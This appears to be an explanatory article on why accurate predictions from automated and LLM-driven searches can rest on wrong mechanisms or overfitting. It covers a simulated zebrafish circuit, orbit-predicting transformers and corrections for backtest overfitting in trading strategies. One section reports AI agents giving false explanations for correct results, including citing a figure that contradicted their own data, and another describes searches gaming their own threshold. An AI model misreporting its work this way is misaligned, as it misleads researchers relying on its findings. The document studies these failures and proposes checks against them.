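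## A simulated zebrafish brain: accurate predictions from the wrong mechanism

In a study of a simulated zebrafish brain, ERA wrote a model that predicted neural activity almost perfectly, even on test data, but got the wiring wrong. Researchers could detect the error because they knew the simulation's wiring, which they usually don't for a real brain. A wrong mechanism might not matter for a weather forecast or a fast kernel, but neuroscientists often build models to learn how a circuit works.

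### How two models can predict equally well

Suppose a neuron receives a signal *L* from the left eye and a signal *R* from the right eye. Each signal is 1 if that eye sees motion and 0 if it does not. One researcher proposes that the neuron adds the signals, and another that it responds only to the stronger one.

| Eyes that see motion | *L* + *R* | max(*L*, *R*) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
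| Left only | 1 | 1 |
| Right only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

If the experiment never shows motion to both eyes at once, a formula that adds the two eyes' signals and one that takes the stronger signal make identical predictions. As with other proxy failures, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them, but a new stimulus or an intervention can. If each eye sends a signal of 1 when it sees motion, covering one eye while both see motion lowers the neuron's activity from 2 to 1 if the neuron adds the signals, but leaves it at 1 if the neuron follows the stronger one.

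Many other formulas would fit the first three rows just as well, so scoring programs only on those rows does not steer the search towards the true formula.

### A fish with a known circuit

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used simZFish, an open-source simulation of a 4-millimetre zebrafish larva with a body, camera eyes and a nervous system. Like real larvae, the simulated fish swims and turns to follow moving stripes, a reflex that helps real larvae hold their position in a current. Its designers based the neural circuit on experiments with real fish, but every connection is known because the circuit is software.

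The study modelled 36 of the zebrafish's neurons. Eight neurons in the "early pretectum" receive motion signals from the eyes. They feed 24 neurons in the "late pretectum", which combine signals from both eyes. The late pretectum neurons drive four command neurons that control how vigorously the fish swims and which way it turns.

The researchers showed the fish four patterns of moving stripes: outward motion for both eyes, inward motion for both, and two mixed patterns. They recorded 400,000 samples, one per millisecond. They used three patterns for training, validation and testing, and kept the fourth for a separate test under distribution shift.

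A candidate model receives the neurons' current activity, the visual signals and a flag for whether the fish is swimming. It predicts the activity one millisecond later and repeats this for 256 steps, using each prediction as the starting activity for the next. Its score is the mean absolute error over all neurons and steps, where activity ranges from 0 to 1.

The researchers also scored the true circuit in this way. Its error was as low as the computer's numerical precision allows when it received the visual signals, but without them it did worse than a baseline that repeats the last observed activity. The stripes keep the neurons active, so without visual input the true circuit becomes inactive while the recorded activity continues. A search on data that lacked the visual signals would therefore have ranked the correct circuit below this baseline.

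### The search without the wiring diagram

ERA used the LLM Gemini 3 Flash and could write up to 500 programs per search. When ERA had no information about the wiring, its best program was number 422, a neural network with 256 internal variables that do not correspond to parts of the circuit. The program's error was 0.00005 on test data from the three familiar patterns, almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods. Its error rose to 0.14 on the fourth pattern, nearly 3,000 times higher than on the familiar ones.

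To see what had gone wrong, Lueckmann and colleagues compared the model's *effective connectivity* with that of the true circuit. Effective connectivity measures how much a small change in one neuron's activity alters the predicted activity of another a moment later:

*J*(*i*, *j*) = change in neuron *i* at the next step / small change in neuron *j* now

With 36 neurons, this gives a table of 1,296 numbers. The researchers calculated it with the visual input switched off, at 11 activity levels from 0 to 1, and averaged the results. In the true circuit, neurons in the late pretectum depend on those in the early pretectum and do not influence each other. The model's predictions for the late neurons instead depended mostly on the late neurons' own recent activity and little on the early neurons.

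This is a *statistical shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the available data well without reflecting the mechanism. It probably worked because the activity changes slowly. At rest, an early neuron moves only 1% of the way towards its new level each millisecond, and the late neurons follow the early ones. The last value of a late neuron therefore predicts its next value very well, as long as the stimuli are familiar.

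The prompt had warned the LLM against this, stating that the test would include unseen visual patterns and that the model "must capture the underlying causal rules, not memorize training sequences". A comment in the winning code even explains that one setting was chosen for robustness to new conditions. But ERA chose programs by their error on familiar patterns, and the warning did not change how they were scored.

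### The search with the wiring diagram

For a second search, the researchers added a description of the circuit's structure to the prompt. It listed which early neurons connect to which late ones, but not how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit. This is a *structural prior*, an assumption about a model's form that researchers make before fitting it to data. The best program in this search was number 445.

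| Measure (lower is better) | Best program, no wiring | Best program, with wiring | Median of top 50, no wiring | Median of top 50, with wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Error on the new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Connectivity error | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Impulse-response error, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
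| Impulse-response error, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The connectivity error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the model's table and the true one. Dividing it by 36, the square root of the table's 1,296 entries, gives the typical error of a single entry. This fell from about 0.23 to 0.007. The new model also reproduced the pattern of excitation and inhibition between the early and late pretectum, which was not in the prompt.

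In the impulse-response test, a simulated intervention, the researchers switched on one neuron, or all of them at once, and watched how the activity died away. The model from the first search produced oscillations that the real circuit does not have. The model from the second search closely matched the true decay, including how it differed between a resting and a swimming fish.

The prompt guaranteed part of this success by specifying that late neurons do not depend on their own past. Because the winning program followed this constraint, it could not use the shortcut, and many entries in the table were correct from the start. Its actual discoveries were the signs and strengths of the remaining connections.

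Besides the wiring diagram, the prompt specified which visual signal drives each early neuron, that swimming switches how fast these neurons update, and that late neurons respond within the same time step. Someone with only a wiring diagram of a real brain would not automatically know these things. The study did not test the search with the wiring alone, or with missing or wrong connections, so it is unclear how much the search depended on each piece of information. The models predicted only the activity of the 36 neurons and took the fish's swimming as an input, although Google Research describes the result as circuits that link the stimulus to the motor response.

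Comparing only the best programs also overstates the typical difference. On the new pattern, the best program without wiring had 518 times the error of the best program with it, but the median errors of the top 50 differed by a factor of 28. The top-scoring program in the first search happened to generalise much worse than most of its close competitors.

The medians should also worry a researcher working on a real brain. Half of the top 50 programs without wiring had an error of 0.008 or less on the new pattern, which many neuroscientists would consider a success. Yet the connectivity errors in this group hardly varied, with the middle half between 7.55 and 7.73. Lueckmann and colleagues treat a low error on new stimuli as a strong sign of the right mechanism. That error did distinguish the two searches, but within the first search a moderately low error was little evidence that a program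 had the right wiring.

Interventions are a stronger test, because they can break the correlations that a shortcut relies on. In living animals, researchers can use light to activate or silence chosen neurons, a technique called optogenetics. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend judging models on such perturbations or on new kinds of stimuli. They cite a 2025 study by Sourmpis and colleagues in which biologically constrained models performed better under optogenetic perturbations than generic networks did.

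The simulation was an easy case because it had no measurement noise, the researchers could see every relevant neuron and input, and they had only one new pattern to test on. A failure under these conditions is strong evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee the right mechanism. The success with the wiring diagram is weaker evidence about real brains, where the data are noisy and incomplete.

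### Real zebrafish recordings

ERA had already done well on *ZAPBench* (2025), a benchmark based on a two-hour recording of a real zebrafish larva's whole brain while the animal responded to different visual stimuli. The recording contains the activity of 71,721 neurons at 7,879 time points, a little under a second apart. Given four time points, a model must predict the next 32.

Aygün and colleagues report that ERA's main model beat every other method at all forecast lengths except the shortest, one step ahead. A second search, aimed only at that forecast, produced a model that beat the other methods there too. The strongest competitor analysed the three-dimensional video of the brain and took 36 hours to train on 16 high-end graphics processors, while ERA's models trained in under two hours on one older processor.

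These are real gains in prediction, measured on held-out data. But nobody knows the fish's true circuit, so nobody can calculate a connectivity error for these models. The test data also came from the same stimulus conditions as the training data, and the simulated fish's faulty model passed that kind of test.

The benchmark may even favour the wrong models. Lueckmann, who worked on both projects, and colleagues point out that ZAPBench has models predict brain activity from earlier activity. In the simulation, the true circuit failed when tested this way. A real fish also smells, hears and feels touch, and the data may not include those signals. The researchers propose giving models the activity of the sensory neurons and having them predict activity further along the circuit.

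Aygün and colleagues also asked ERA for a more biological model. This model simulated each neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of how nerve cells produce electrical signals. It predicted about as well as the ordinary forecasting methods but less well than the video model. It also had no wiring diagram, so it simulated the neurons separately and used a learned correction for their effects on each other. Realistic equations for single cells would not show whether that correction resembles the actual connections.

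According to Google's *How we built one of the most ambitious datasets in brain activity*, its researchers are mapping the wiring of the brain of the fish used in the benchmark. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project with Google and Harvard, offers draft maps of a fish whose brain activity the teams also recorded. It is probably the same fish. The maps cover about 140,000 neurons, and correcting them will take an estimated 35 years of human work, shared among many annotators. Other laboratories can request a draft if they agree not to submit papers based on it before 1 December 2027. Independent tests of ERA's approach on a real brain may therefore be slow to appear.

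### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler predicted the planets' orbits by describing them as ellipses, without a mechanism, and Newton later explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns the force behind them.

They trained a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions on new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, to summarise its answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

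*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The network's answers produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the distance does not appear at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the formula search was not at fault.

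A network originally trained only to predict the next move in the board game Othello gave a similar result. When the researchers trained it to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often placed pieces wrongly, but the legal next moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to design choices. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to make the network robust to its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received as input.

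Two positions are enough for Newton's approach. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

and the acceleration comes from the force. When the network saw only two positions, the researchers could read the force from its internal activity almost exactly, with an *R*² of about 0.999. When it saw 100, they could read the shape of the ellipse just as well, but the force only with an *R*² of about 0.9. The network had become a follower of Kepler.

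It also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A search that ranked these networks by prediction error would therefore have chosen the ellipse-based network. The ellipse is correct for a single planet around a single star, but it can't be used to work out what happens when a second star passes by. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to work better in unfamiliar situations, though they did not test this.

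They limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need no more. Lueckmann and colleagues likewise took their wiring from the true circuit. In both studies a simple assumption led to the right mechanism, but the researchers could choose that assumption because they already knew the answer. On an open problem, a wrong assumption could rule out the right mechanism.

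### Correct results with false explanations

When AI agents write up their findings, they can give the wrong explanation for a correct result. Eulig (2026) calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" in *Position*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Eulig asked agents to find a way to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of the light these particles produce in a simulated detector in ice.

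One good method is to measure the share of light that arrives within about a nanosecond of the first photon. At 10 metres, this is 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. Three agents tried something similar but measured the share that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's total duration. At 10 metres, they got 69% for muons and 92% for electrons. This separated the two clearly, and the agents explained the difference by saying that electrons produce a sharper initial burst.

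The nanosecond measurement shows that the explanation is false. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so a few are likely to arrive very late, which stretches the event's duration and puts most of the light in its first quarter. The difference disappears at 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons.

Eulig ran 20 episodes with the agent Claude Opus 4.6 and found a correct result with a false or overgeneralised explanation in four of them. For a smaller trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full paper reports three such episodes out of eight, but the ICML abstract of *Position* reports four. The discrepancy probably comes from an episode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed near-perfect separation at 10 metres, although its own data showed a result close to chance. The full paper classifies that episode as a wrong answer.

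In five episodes, Eulig gave Claude instructions containing a deliberately false claim about electrons, and Claude rejected it every time after checking the data. But in one of these episodes, Claude then defended its preferred measure by claiming a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds in the muons' arrival times, when its own table showed 6.7. When the agents were prompted to challenge their conclusions, the problem occurred in none of Claude's five episodes but in both of Gemini's.

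Eulig proposes a check with four steps:

1. Take the agent's explanation of why its method works.
2. Derive a prediction from it for a nearby condition that the agent did not use as support, such as "at 20 metres, the spread will be larger for electrons".
3. Run the simulation under that condition, or look up the result if it already exists.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the explanation before anyone accepts the claim.

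This flagged four of the seven cases. The other three were the agents that measured shares of the total duration. Exposing them required a comparison with the nanosecond method, which a researcher working on a new problem would not have. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so the fact that they caught all seven cases does not show how well they would work on new episodes. A wrong explanation can also pass if it happens to predict correctly in the conditions tested.

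The study is small, and Eulig alone decided which explanations were false. It shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. With 4 cases in 20, the true rate for Claude on this task could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and newer models may do better or worse.

Another option is to grade the explanation directly. In *EurekaBench* (2026), agents run experiments on a simulated *C. elegans*, a tiny worm whose nervous system biologists know well, and a reviewer compares the mechanism they propose with accepted assumptions about the worm. The reviewer must judge the mechanism by what it does, not by the names of its quantities, to guard against programs that label a variable "inhibition" when the variable does something else. The drawback is that a correct discovery would lose marks if it overturned one of the assumptions.

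### When prediction is enough

Many users of a model do not need its mechanism. Eulig accepts that testing on held-out data is enough when a model will be used under the same conditions it was tested in. A hospital that wants to know how many beds to prepare next week can rely on a model that has forecast well in live use, whatever formula it uses.

Satellite measurement is another such use. NASA's OCO-2 satellite measures carbon dioxide precisely but covers little of the Earth's surface and returns to each place only every 16 days. Google Research describes a model, developed with ERA, that estimates carbon dioxide every 10 minutes using images from a weather satellite not designed to measure it. Its developers compared the estimates with OCO-2 data from other years and with measurements from instruments on the ground. If the estimates keep matching such measurements, it makes little difference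 how the network produces them.

The purpose can change, though. One of that model's inputs is the day of the year, and carbon dioxide levels follow the seasons, so a model could get much of its accuracy from the date. That would not matter for a map of typical levels, but a regulator looking for an unreported source of emissions would need to know that the model responds to the gas itself.

A model must capture the mechanism when someone plans to change the system or to use the model where no test data exist. ERA's ZAPBench models could reasonably fill a gap in a recording made under familiar conditions. They would be a poor basis for deciding which neurons to silence to stop a seizure, because silencing neurons changes the correlations the models learned to use for prediction.

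## Trading strategies: estimating the probability that a search has overfitted

Investors, like hospitals, can use a forecast without understanding its mechanism, as long as it keeps working. Quantitative traders, who trade by mathematical rules, faced the problem of overfitted searches long before LLMs could write programs, because a computer can test millions of rules on the same past prices. In 2014, finance researchers published two methods to account for this. One estimates how often the winner of a search would do no better than a typical candidate on other data. The other raises the score a winner needs as the number of attempts grows. Researchers could apply both to program searches such as ERA's, but the first can underestimate the risk of overfitting when earlier scores have guided the search.

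### One price history and millions of strategies

Traders judge a strategy by a *backtest*, a simulation of how it would have performed on past prices. The usual score is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Analysts normally annualise it, which for daily returns means multiplying by √252, since a year has about 252 trading days. A strategy that gains 0.05% on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8.

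An annual Sharpe ratio measured over *T* years has a standard error of roughly 1/√*T*, or 0.45 for five years. The best of 100 independent, worthless strategies will on average score 2.5 standard errors above zero, or about 1.1. A fund that held the S&P 500 had a ratio of 0.98 from 2017 to 2021, so luck alone can produce a backtest that appears to beat the market.

Analysts can easily generate new trading strategies but have only a limited price history to test them on. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, point out that even a simple rule for following price trends has at least five adjustable settings, which gives billions of combinations across thousands of securities. Real patterns also tend to be weak because competitors' trading erodes them. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying a fairly small number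 of strategies is enough to produce an impressive backtest, and criticises analysts for rarely reporting how many they tried.

The standard safeguard against overfitting is to hold back some data for a final test. Bailey and colleagues object that researchers already know how markets behaved in the held-back years, that one short test period may mislead, and that the method does not account for the number of strategies tried. The last objection goes too far, because a single test on untouched data assesses the chosen strategy fairly however many others the researcher discarded. In practice, though, financial test data are rarely untouched and usually cover too short a period.

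*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 strategies from Quantopian, a website where people wrote and tested trading programs. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later ratio. The gap between the two was larger for strategies that their designers had backtested more often. Noise partly explains why the two ratios were so weakly related, since the later records could be as short as six months, and a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4.

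### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues define the *probability of backtest overfitting* (PBO) as the probability that the strategy with the best score on one set of data ranks below the median on another. Their procedure for estimating it needs only the recorded returns of every strategy:

1. Put the returns in a table with one row per day and one column per strategy.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, keeping the days in order.
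3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks.
4. For each choice, find the strategy with the best score on the chosen blocks, and rank it against the others on the remaining blocks.
5. Calculate the share of choices in which this winner finishes in the lower half.

Suppose a researcher has tried three strategies and divides the history into four blocks. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score here is total profit instead of the Sharpe ratio.

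| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 7 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Four blocks give six splits.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner and its profit | Profits of X, Y and Z on the other blocks | Winner's place there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Y, 8 | 9, −2, 3 | Third |
| A and C | X, 6 | 6, 1, 5 | First |
| A and D | Y, 7 | 7, −1, 4 | Third |
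| B and C | X, 7 | 5, 7, 4 | Second |
| B and D | X, 6 | 6, 5, 3 | First |
| C and D | X, 9 | 3, 8, 5 | Third |

The winner comes last in three of the six splits and second in one. To decide how to count second place, the procedure converts each rank into a *logit*:

*λ* = ln(*ω* / (1 − *ω*)), where *ω* = rank / (number of strategies + 1)

The worst strategy has rank 1. PBO is the share of splits in which *λ* is zero or less. Second place among three gives *ω* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0, so it counts as a failure and PBO is 4/6, or 67%. Counting only third places as failures would give 50%. How a middle rank is counted matters little when there are many strategies, and it doesn't matter when their number is even, because no strategy can then rank exactly in the middle.

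Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks for most purposes, which gives 12,870 splits. Each half is used once to choose a strategy and once to test one, so differences in difficulty between periods cannot by themselves make the test results look worse overall.

### Reading the result

In one demonstration, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random prices and tried 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on certain days of the month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and PBO was 55%. They then generated prices with a real rise at the start of each month. The best version's Sharpe ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.54, but PBO fell to 13%.

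A search among worthless strategies should produce a PBO near 50% on average, because the winner on one half of the data is equally likely to finish above or below the median on the other. In another test, they gave 100 strategies random returns, adjusted each series so that its Sharpe ratio over the whole period was exactly zero, and found a PBO of nearly 100%. The adjustment causes the higher value. If a strategy's profits add up to zero, a gain in one half means an equal loss in the other, so the winner on one half must do badly on the other.

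Their accuracy tests used series adjusted in the same way. PBO differed from the theoretical value by 2.1 percentage points on average and 9.9 at most, nearly always on the pessimistic side. These results are reassuring about the calculation but are weaker evidence of its accuracy on ordinary, unadjusted returns.

PBO also measures only how strategies rank against each other, just as a stable ranking on ImageNet doesn't show how accurate the models are. A group of equally good strategies will have a high PBO because their order is random, although any of them would make money. PBO will also be low whenever the winner reliably beats much worse strategies, even though it may still lose money.

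### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The second correction deals with the level of the score. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. Their method compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the ratio that the luckiest of *N* worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

threshold = *s* × [0.423 × *z*(1 − 1/*N*) + 0.577 × *z*(1 − 1/(*eN*))]

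Here *s* is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried, *e* is about 2.718, and *z*(*p*) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. The expression in square brackets is about 2.5 for 100 trials, 3.3 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. The threshold is zero when only a single strategy, specified in advance, is tested.

The *deflated Sharpe ratio* (DSR) is a probability between 0 and 1, despite its name:

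DSR = Φ((*SR* − threshold) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g* × *SR* + (*k* − 1) × *SR*² / 4))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *T* is the number of returns, *g* is their skewness, and *k* is their kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are. *SR* and the threshold are for a single period, such as a day. The denominator reduces confidence in strategies that earn small, steady profits and occasionally suffer a large loss.

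*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) applied both corrections to strategies composed by LLMs. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading large American companies, using approved components that could not use future prices. Including a few reference strategies, the record contained 102 trials. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, well above the 1.15 from holding all the shares in equal amounts.

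The threshold after 102 trials was 1.21. For daily returns the denominator is close to 1, so the winning strategy was about (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 = 1.07 standard errors above the threshold. This gives a DSR of 0.86, below the usual requirement of 0.95. Without the correction, the strategy would have been 3.8 standard errors above zero and looked almost certain to be real. On data from 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18.

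PBO was only 0.01 despite this collapse, because the winner kept its rank among strategies that mostly lost money. In a second experiment, on 39 funds covering several asset classes, PBO was 0.80, and the LLM's best strategy fell from a ratio of 0.37 to −0.23. PBO correctly indicated a problem in the second experiment, as DSR did in the first.

Neither correction detects leakage. Gençay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and a DSR of 1.00, and did even better on the later data, which it also traded using next-day returns. An LLM can have a similar advantage if its training text describes the period on which researchers test it.

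A failure to pass is also only weak evidence that a strategy is worthless. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of new data before its result is two standard errors above zero. In five shorter searches, Gençay found strategies that all made money in 2022–2025, with ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. None passed, but four years of data is too little to tell whether they were good or lucky.

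### Recording every trial

Both corrections need a complete record of what the search tried, and few papers on LLM trading provide one. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) examined 91 papers, of which 75 tested a trading method. Seven of the 75 adjusted a result for the number of trials. Another 23 reported a count, but 13 of these counted repeated runs of one configuration, which measure variation between runs rather than the size of the search. On a strict reading, only 17 of the 75 papers (23%) disclosed their search or corrected for it.

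Zhang chose the papers for this audit and used LLMs to code them, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Zhang also found that 51 papers might have tested their LLM on a period covered by its training text. Only one of them controlled for this.

A record of trials is more convincing if researchers cannot edit it undetected. In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang (2026) describes a system in which an LLM proposes trading rules and a fixed program tests them. The system records every proposal, crash and result in a ledger. Each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone deletes a failed trial, the codes no longer match. The system rejects near-copies before testing them. It can open the final test data only once for each candidate, and it writes a permanent receipt before doing so.

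One rule for trading options had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 on the first set of data and 3.34 on the second. The ratio fell to 0.26 on the final test, and Zhang rejected the rule. The last two sets of data each covered only about six months, so chance could explain much of the fall. The rejection is still reasonable, because average profit per trade dropped by about 90% and the rule lost money in half of the final period.

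Two findings from the same project passed the tests Zhang had set for them. One was that shares with a high proportion of trading outside the public exchanges later did worse, in every year from 2021 to 2026. The other was that the shares that fell most on days of a market-wide crash tended to recover.

### When the correction becomes a target

In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (November 2026) moved the DSR threshold into the search. The system recalculated the threshold after each trial and accepted only strategies that scored above it. This creates a new way to exploit the score, because the threshold depends on the spread *s* as well as the number of trials. Testing mediocre strategies adds to the number of trials but reduces the spread, which can lower the threshold.

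Suppose 100 strategies have a spread of 0.5, which gives a threshold of about 1.27. If the search adds 30 strategies with exactly average scores, the multiplier rises from 2.53 to 2.62 but the spread falls to 0.44. The threshold drops to about 1.15, so a strategy that had narrowly failed may now pass. Gençay calls this *variance dilution*. Adding 30 near-average strategies to recorded searches lowered the threshold by a median of 0.18.

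Gençay proposes two defences: a minimum value for the spread, and a rule that the threshold must never fall. The second removes the direct benefit of dilution, although the search may then avoid unusual strategies that could raise the threshold permanently. Bailey and colleagues had similarly warned that although researchers can use PBO to judge a search, a search that tries to minimise PBO will overfit to it.

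With the threshold in the loop, 36 of 37 searches reported no certifiable strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. For every selected strategy, including the one that passed, the confidence interval on later data included zero. The intervals were wide, typically 0.9 in either direction, so they rule out only large profits. Gençay did not plant a strategy known to be good, so the experiment cannot show how often the threshold would reject one.

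The trials in the same study resembled each other so closely that about 100 strategies amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones by one measure, and 10 to 32 by another. A threshold based on the full count is therefore stricter than necessary. But using the smaller number inside the search would make dilution easier, because near-copies would lower both the effective count and the spread.

### Building the table from a program search

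An AI system that searches for scientific software could save the data for PBO with almost no extra effort by keeping each program's score on every validation item, or at least on every block of items, instead of only the average. In one window of ERA's COVID-19 study, the table of scores would have six rows, one for each forecast date, and up to 2,000 columns, one for each program. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six dates for selecting a program and leave the other three for testing it.

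The blocks should be *exchangeable*, meaning it makes no difference which ones a researcher uses for choosing and which for testing. Randomly divided photographs meet this condition, but the COVID-19 forecasts do not, because forecasts made a week apart predict three of the same weeks. A program that guesses one of those weeks correctly by luck scores better on both halves, which makes PBO too low. Leaving gaps between blocks would help, but there is little room for them with only six dates.

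PBO can also mislead when the list of programs is complete. Suppose half of the 2,000 programs barely work and the rest are equally good. The winner on one half of the data will always be a good program and will almost always finish above the median on the other half, so PBO will be close to zero even though the choice among the good programs is pure luck. Keeping only the programs with the highest overall scores would make PBO too high instead. If their totals are nearly equal, a high score on one half of the data implies a low score on the other, as in the test with Sharpe ratios of exactly zero.

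Bailey and colleagues advise entering only the final result of each guided search in the PBO table. For ERA's test of 50 forecasting strategies, the table would have 50 columns. Gençay's PBO of 0.01 came from a table of every recorded trial, many of them poor, which may be why it was so low. DSR instead requires the full count of trials, but it transfers less easily to scientific software. Its threshold assumes that a worthless candidate scores zero on average and that the whole spread of scores is due to luck. In a program search, much of that spread comes from real differences between early drafts and finished programs.

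The most serious problem occurs when the validation scores have already guided the search. The contestant in the Kaggle example scored 60% by combining random guesses. If a researcher divides those test items into halves, the combined entry will score about 60% on both, because it was built using all of them. It will rank first on both halves of every split, so PBO will be zero even though the entry has no skill. Calculating PBO from only the final results does not solve this, because every block of data has influenced every finished program.

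A valid table therefore needs scores that played no part in the search, such as those from the separate selection set in AIRA2. If there is too little data for that, researchers can run the whole search on one half of the blocks, test the winner on the other half, and then swap the halves. ERA's single-cell searches took about seven hours each, so running one split in both directions would take about 14 hours, and thousands of splits would be impractical. The compression test is another option for a guided search, but its guarantee is weak when there are few validation items.
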